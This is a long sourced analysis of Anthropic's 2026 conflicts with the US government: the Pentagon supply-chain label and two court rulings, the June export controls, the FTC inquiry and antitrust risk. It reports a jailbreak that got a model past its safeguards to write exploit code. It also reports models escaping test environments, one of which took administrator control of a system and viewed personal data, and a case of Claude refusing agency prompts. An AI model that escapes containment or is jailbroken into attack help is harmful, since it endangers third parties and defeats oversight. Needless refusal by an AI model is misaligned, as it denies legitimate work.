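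The label also affected other military contractors that had built Claude into their products. The Pentagon wanted Claude out of those products too, and just dropping Anthropic would not have achieved that. Axios called the designation a "very blunt force tool" but arguably the best one available for that purpose. This is a better defense of the label than the sabotage theory, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

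### Whether the restrictions ever got in the way

Anthropic said that its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission to date", but qualified this with "to the best of our knowledge". The qualification matters because Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with its model. A commander might have dropped a plan because of the restrictions without telling the company.

In court, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude refused some prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stronger safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court found no evidence of malice or that the agency was unhappy with the result.

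The incident shows that a company's safeguards can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work, but it did not involve the military or either of the contested restrictions. The Pentagon had an obvious reason to cite a better example if it had one, although some examples might be classified.

The military also kept using Claude in a war after calling Anthropic a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI, said it would be more than a month before the Pentagon began moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. This fits Anthropic's claim that the restrictions had not been much of a barrier, but it doesn't prove they were harmless, since the Pentagon had no replacement ready.

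None of this fully answers the Pentagon's main concern, which was about future operations. The surveillance restriction might well have blocked the analysis of purchased data that Axios' source described. No comparable report describes a specific weapons plan that Anthropic's terms would have stopped.

### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than the six months Hegseth had planned, which ended at the end of August. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in June the department announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the military intelligence platform run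 by the software company Palantir, had moved "months ago".

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were getting friendlier. According to the district court, by late August the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in a range of sensitive areas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the export controls in June, told Axios in early September, "We trust Anthropic." He said the company had done what the administration asked and was "back on the right side".

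Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, both at the Pentagon and for the defense industry. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that personality differences involving Amodei had made the clash worse, and that Anthropic had been giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. Brown's larger role may have helped elsewhere in the administration, but it did not change the Pentagon's position.

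The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting, attributed the delay in removing them to the number of systems that contained Claude. In the meantime, the department had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

Michael said that the change had "been great". He said troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he had led the fight with Anthropic, so he may be biased. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems. This official was complaining about the government's systems, which did not allow agents or access to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

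For someone buying Anthropic shares in November, the Pentagon's completed move to other suppliers matters more than these reviews. In February the Pentagon needed Claude and had no quick replacement, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. By the time of the offering, the Pentagon had already switched to three other suppliers. A settlement could still remove the label, but Anthropic would then have to win the Pentagon back as a customer.

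## What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued the government in two courts on 9 March 2026. It won one case in August and lost the other in September, and so far both rulings stand. There are two cases because Hegseth designated the company under two laws, and companies have to challenge designations under each law in a different court. The loss matters more in practice, since the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its supply chain.

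### Two laws, two courts

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, comes from a 2011 defense act. Congress was worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack, for example through malicious code hidden in components. The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it "rarely used". Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the two laws grant separate powers and that the designations made under them are separate, although Hegseth made both on 3 March.

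| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The heads of the Pentagon and the military departments | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What it covers | Technology for national security systems, such as intelligence, command and weapons systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
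| What the agency must do first | Consult its procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress | Much the same, but also give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies acting first |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

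Both laws let the Pentagon require its contractors to exclude a supplier from their Pentagon work, but not to stop dealing with that supplier in their other business.

Under the 2018 act, a supplier has 60 days after the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in a trial court in San Francisco. It also challenged Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors in the same lawsuit.

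### The California judgment

Anthropic told the California court that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. It also argued that Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 allows, that the agencies had no authority to cut it off, and that the president had no power to order them to. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency pause. The two sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

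On 27 August Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on nearly all its claims. Anthropic lost only the argument about presidential power and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. The most important part of the ruling is about retaliation. To prove it in the Ninth Circuit, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

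The government said the dispute was only a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was arguing in public about how far the government should go in using AI, which she thought was a matter of public concern even though a contract had prompted the argument. She found the government's motive in Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press.

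The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not convinced, partly because the Pentagon had recorded no such risk until the dispute became public. She also cited the government's claim in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

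That last inference seems weak. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the designation would follow if Anthropic refused the terms, which suggests that accepting them would have prevented it. Lin herself thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

Governments have more freedom to react to the speech of their employees and contractors than to other people's. Lin held that the looser test for such speech did not apply, because the Pentagon had gone well beyond ending a contract and had tried to stop private companies from trading with Anthropic at all. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

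Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. On her reading, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow proper procedure. Hegseth wrote to Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic and after Hegseth had announced the result.

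The Pentagon's reasons changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government was relying on the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot change a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence.

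Michael had two more specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin gave these complaints little weight, since the first was about an offer to relax the limits, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The first complaint still seems to me a reasonable basis for rejecting the contract, because the military would not want to call a supplier in the middle of a battle, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

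On the Fifth Amendment claim, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore owed the company notice and a chance to reply unless there was an emergency, which it had not shown.

Lin decided to cancel the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and to issue a permanent injunction, leaving the exact terms to a separate order. The government had conceded that no law authorized the ban but refused to agree to an injunction against it. MeriTalk reported that the judgment also covers orders from eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Claude. The SEC, which later reviewed the share offering, had also told its staff to remove Claude, but the claim over such orders failed against the SEC because Lin did not think it had made a final decision.

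The judgment still allows the Pentagon to end its relationship with Anthropic by lawful means. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, nevertheless thought it went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that it gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon can avoid that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, except where contractors have built Claude into their own products. The government raised that problem in court, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to offer ways to handle it.

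The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had 60 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, but no press report has confirmed that it did.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went straight to three appeals judges. Trump appointed two of them, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson. In April the panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

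At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth should have tried something less intrusive first, such as not buying the product. The court seemed unconvinced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court combined the two petitions.

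The panel rejected both petitions by two votes to one on 25 September, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the main holding, which was that the Pentagon had enough support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems, or letting contractors do so, was a "statutorily covered national-security risk".

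The wording of the 2018 act may have made this easier, because the Pentagon did not have to call an American company an adversary. But the act refers to sabotage and manipulation, and critics doubt that Congress had contract disputes in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

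The majority agreed with Anthropic on two of the three things it had to prove for its retaliation claim: the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy, and excluding Claude plainly harmed the company. But the judges saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas relied mainly on the order of events, in a part of the opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. Amodei published his long essay in January, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only when they collapsed. Katsas thought the insults in Hegseth's post were a poor guide to whether his decision was lawful, and that apart from them the post was about the contract.

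Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not authorize the Pentagon's action. In her view that was enough to decide the case, so she did not consider the First Amendment retaliation claim, which the other two judges rejected.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different designations, and neither has authority over the other. Lin's judgment cancels the designation under section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the one under section 4713 in force. Lin also ruled on Trump's order and the ban on all commercial activity, which look much more like punishment than a decision to stop using a product. A judge could reasonably think that the ban was retaliation and that the narrower exclusion was not.

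The two courts do disagree, however, about why the Pentagon acted, though both looked at the same few weeks. I think each is partly right. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract and came two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports Katsas. But Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists the company's behavior in the press as a reason for the designation. If both motives were real, the result depends on how the law treats mixed motives. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the company's speech, which is hard because its own memo cites that speech as a reason.

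### What customers may do now

A defense contractor may not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Michael made clear in a September post that the California judgment did not change the Pentagon's position. The D.C. Circuit has since upheld the label.

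The same contractor may use Claude for everything else. A company that makes both fighter jets and airliners can use it to design the airliners.

It is less clear what happens when the two kinds of work overlap, for example if engineers used Claude to write code that later went into a military product. Trade groups told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" about such cases. One of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had made contractors' position more uncertain. The association had backed Anthropic in court, but its worry seems fair.

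Civilian agencies may buy Claude or decline to for ordinary reasons. Under the designation, commercial customers with no Pentagon work can still use Anthropic's products as they did before February.

### What could happen next

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the panel gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

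The court had not answered by 20 November, and no decision had been reported by early December. A rehearing needs the votes of a majority of the eligible judges. Eleven judges were eligible in June, when the D.C. Circuit granted a rehearing in another case involving the administration, *In re: Donald J. Trump* (2026). Democratic presidents appointed seven of them.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's case has a better chance than most of getting one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, and expected it to rehear this one too. Three cases are a small sample, but given Henderson's dissent and the makeup of the court, I also think a rehearing is more likely than not.

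A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force, probably for months, unless the court also suspended it. It is not certain that the court can do that. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* notes that the government argued in the spring that the 2018 act gives the judges no power to suspend a designation, and that the judges avoided the question.

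If Anthropic then won, the effect would depend on the court's reason. A ruling that the act does not cover contract disputes would remove the label and make it hard for the Pentagon to impose it again, but a ruling that Hegseth skipped a step might change very little. In August the same court found that the Pentagon had not followed the right procedure when it listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

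If the court refuses to rehear the case, the label stays and Anthropic has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The justices take very few cases, but they would be more likely to take this one if the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, because two appeals courts would then disagree. A Supreme Court case would take a long time and could leave shareholders worse off, because a ruling for the Pentagon on retaliation would apply nationwide and could undermine the California judgment, which currently protects Anthropic from the much broader ban.

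A settlement would be the quickest way to end the dispute, since the Pentagon can withdraw the designation at any time. Contractors could then use Claude in their military work again without waiting for a court. But if Anthropic settled while the September ruling still stood, the ruling would probably remain a precedent, and a later defense secretary could use it against Anthropic or one of its competitors.

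## Export controls and other federal powers over the company

The Pentagon's label restricts Claude in military work, so most of Anthropic's customers can ignore it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was about foreign users, but it led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack.

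At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg story.

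Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

The flaw was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

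The two sides disagree about how bad the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. That would have been serious, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts.

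Anthropic said the technique had exposed nothing of the kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the company's tests could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized a letter against the controls, and dozens of security executives signed it. As Roytburg reported, they called the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

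Anthropic's version is easier to believe because the company named the models it tested and outside specialists agreed with it. But its tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have got more. The defense was also awkward for a company known for warning about its own technology. Semafor wrote that Anthropic risked giving up the moral high ground by calling Fable "not uniquely good" at finding security flaws in code.

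Accounts also differ on how Anthropic behaved that day. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and that it had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no technical details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

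These accounts contradict each other about the retreat, but they are compatible on the more important point that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and it did not do so until the letter arrived. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) likewise cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

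### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, the co-founder who later took on more of the company's dealings with the White House. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put the standoff at 18 days. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before the order, returned to the public on 1 July after almost three weeks. Some of the organizations that had Mythos 5 before the order, including foreign ones, had to wait longer.

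According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had to promise in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier wrongly flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for research. It had already been doing some of this testing with federal agencies for nearly two years.

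The filing still listed export controls as a risk in October because of Lutnick's reservation. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, and Commerce would decide whether Anthropic had kept its word. The cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted in June that the two sides would make up quickly and that "in six weeks it'll happen again". It did not happen again that soon, but the conditions that worried him remain. Every model has jailbreaks, as Anthropic admits, so someone could bring officials a new one at any time.

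### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly about chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The letters normally concern particular buyers, and a ban on access for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

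The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal grounds for the controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

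The firm thought there was some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. It had more doubts about the rest:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers that a developer would have to copy to move a model elsewhere.
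- Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that this kind of remote access to software was not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allows. Members of Congress also questioned the order, writing to Lutnick on 18 June that it appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for the whole AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

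Commerce might well have lost in court, but whether such an order is lawful may not matter much to shareholders, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and courts take months to rule. The legal theory would apply equally to OpenAI, Google or any other American developer that sells access to a model online, but in June Commerce used it only against Anthropic.

### The White House framework for new models

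On 2 June, ten days before the controls, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic had worked for weeks with several agencies as they developed the approach.

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot force a private company to submit a product for approval unless a law already gives the president that power. A developer is therefore free to decline, though doing so may be risky in practice. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that the Fable 5 release would be the first test of the new order. The export controls followed three days after that release, and developers now know this when deciding whether to cooperate.

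In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and put off the full public launch. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. So Anthropic's closest rival also had to hold back a major product, but it did so before customers had started relying on it.

The remaining risk is that reviews take longer or become compulsory. Anthropic might not object to a compulsory review. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear, fair process based on technical facts. A fixed wait for every developer would be easier to plan around than another Friday evening letter, and it would delay Anthropic's competitors too.

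### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It began looking into AI companies in summer 2026, and in October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information similar to subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed both companies had received them.

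Each FTC demand ran to 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the FTC also demanded that some of the company's executives testify.

The FTC is still gathering evidence. It has not accused Anthropic of breaking the law and may never do so. If it does, such cases usually end in a settlement in which the company accepts restrictions for many years. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

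As a consumer protection agency, the FTC would have good reason to ask about incidents disclosed in Anthropic's own filing, whatever it thought of the company's politics. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four models had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A testing error had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

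The investigation looks fairly even so far. OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents as Anthropic, and the spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. The agency named only Anthropic, and doing so on the day of the company's filing hardly helped the share sale. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny, but that reads too much into a difference in publicity.

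The FTC has also investigated Anthropic's rivals. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, and Anthropic is not among those listed in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

### Antitrust and the supplier deals

The filing's antitrust warning is about Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The FTC and the Justice Department can challenge an investment that may substantially reduce competition, even if the investor buys only part of a company. They can also challenge contracts that shut competitors out.

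These deals are an obvious subject for such questions because the same companies play several roles. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. It also supplies computing power and sells both Claude and competing models through its cloud service. Its researchers then found the jailbreak that led to the export controls. Amazon may simply have been worried about security, and some reports suggest it went to Anthropic first. Still, Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases".

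Little has happened so far. In January 2024, the FTC voted 3–0 to study Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, along with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and gave the companies 45 days to answer its questions. The FTC used its power to collect information for research, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC is separately investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolizes parts of the business software market. In February 2026 it sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The case would probably affect Anthropic only if it changed how Microsoft sells other companies' AI.

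A future case could force an investor to sell its stake or rewrite a computing contract. OpenAI depends on similar deals and faces a similar risk. This matter has less to do with Anthropic's conflict with the administration than any other in the filing.

### How a nationalization might work

To nationalize Anthropic, the government would have to use its power to take private property for fair compensation. Porcaro notes that shareholders could object if the president tried to do this without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. Porcaro says Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Congress would presumably want to discuss a purchase of that size.

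Buying a majority of the ordinary shares would be cheaper but would not give the government control. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, so 51% of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about a quarter of all votes. Porcaro's more original idea is that the government could take just two shares, the co-founders' special share and the share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the board. Together they control the company, but neither carries any right to its profits, so a court might set a fairly low price for them.

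Ordinary shareholders would keep their stock, but the company would have a new and possibly careless manager. Their claim to compensation might also be weak, because a public benefit corporation may lawfully put its mission ahead of their returns, and the filing warns that the trust may act against their financial interests. Porcaro admits that a court might be skeptical of such a maneuver and that engineers could leave. Their departure would make the company worth much less to the government.

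Porcaro's article is a thought experiment, and he does not report that any official has proposed a takeover. Some officials, however, describe AI in terms that could support one. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Rivals with unusual voting structures are also exposed. Porcaro's examples include OpenAI, where a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints the whole board.

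The better reason to doubt nationalization is that the government has cheaper ways to get what it wants. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the military would have gotten Claude on its own terms without having to own the company. In June, the Commerce Department got Fable 5 off the market by sending a letter, without paying anything.

### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

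The best evidence of selective treatment is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale in June. If Anthropic's tests are right, it could already do everything the jailbreak had gotten Fable 5 to do, so a general rule against that capability would have covered both models. Instead, Commerce extended export law in a new way against a company the administration was already fighting in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated two days later. Just Security noted that some observers were already speculating about a connection with the Pentagon's label.

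The best evidence on the other side is that Fable 5 had a more dangerous model, Mythos 5, underneath. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 can only release GPT-5.5's own capabilities, while a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might have released those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too risky for the public. The warning also came from an Anthropic investor with billions of dollars at stake in the company. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model too.

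Commerce allowed Fable 5 back on the market after 18 days, in exchange for a technical fix and promises about security. This also counts against revenge as the main motive, since the administration could have kept Fable 5 off the market through the summer and spoiled the share offering.

Anthropic's own warnings may have helped to bring on the export ban, as critics said. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a Financial Times count of the words in public statements by the company and Amodei. In 2026, five words in every 1,000 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If the warnings did contribute, officials could have acted because they believed them or because they resented them, and only the second would be retaliation.

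Officials probably had a real security concern in June, but they chose a much harsher remedy than the flaw warranted. Their distrust of Anthropic seems the most likely reason. The official who spoke to Fox Business complained mostly about the company's attitude, and Anthropic had just refused a request to withdraw the model. OpenAI agreed to the request it received, but it had already seen what happened to Anthropic. Nobody knows what Commerce would have done if OpenAI had refused, so comparing the two companies cannot settle why officials treated Anthropic so harshly.

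The export controls therefore support the warning about "disproportionate" action reasonably well, but the FTC inquiry and the antitrust questions support it very little. The California court's finding of retaliation doesn't add much support, because that case concerned the earlier actions over military use and did not address the motives behind the June letter.

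## How much business the conflict puts at stake

Nobody has published a full estimate of what the conflict has cost Anthropic, and commentators disagree about whether it does any harm. Some think it seriously threatens the company's value. Others think its effect is small compared with Anthropic's commercial business, which has grown very fast, and a few think it has helped by improving the company's reputation.

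### Three views of the damage

The pessimists mostly wrote just after the government had taken drastic action. In June, Roytburg wrote that investors had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for a government "willing to switch off its flagship product overnight". The cloud analyst David Linthicum told her that Anthropic was hurting itself most by getting into such a fight, and that its future share price could suffer. Foreign customers might also gradually turn to local suppliers, although Europe has no real alternative.

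Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, was much calmer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the public filing, he said he didn't think regulation was a hurdle "per se", because it just sets policies that a company has to follow in each country. That answer does not cover an order aimed at one company, and he did not mention the Pentagon. He worried more about computing power and energy, and wanted the S-1 to cover computing capacity, safety incidents and costs.

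The main optimist is Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software. Just after the June export controls, he said the new feud would "probably boost" Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it* (2026). Anthropic's best month for winning business customers had been the month of the Pentagon's label, and he thought there was "a lot of aura" in having a model called too dangerous to use.

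These three were partly answering different questions. Roytburg asked what the government might do next, Rolfes asked what limits the company's growth in normal times, and Kharazian asked what customers had done so far. A company can have booming sales and still face a small chance of a disastrous government order.

### The $60 billion estimate

Axios gave the largest figure in the coverage, writing in March that the conflict put $60 billion at risk. That was roughly the amount that more than 200 venture capital investors had put into Anthropic, half of it in February. Axios did not estimate lost sales or how much of the money investors were likely to lose, and they would lose all of it only if the company became worthless.

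The sum is also a poor measure of the company's value. Anthropic raised money in February at a valuation of $380 billion, so a 16% fall would have meant a paper loss of about $60 billion.

Axios' alarm was more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because the Pentagon had not yet sent its narrower formal letter. If Hegseth's post had cut off Anthropic's supply of Nvidia chips, investors might have lost most of their money.

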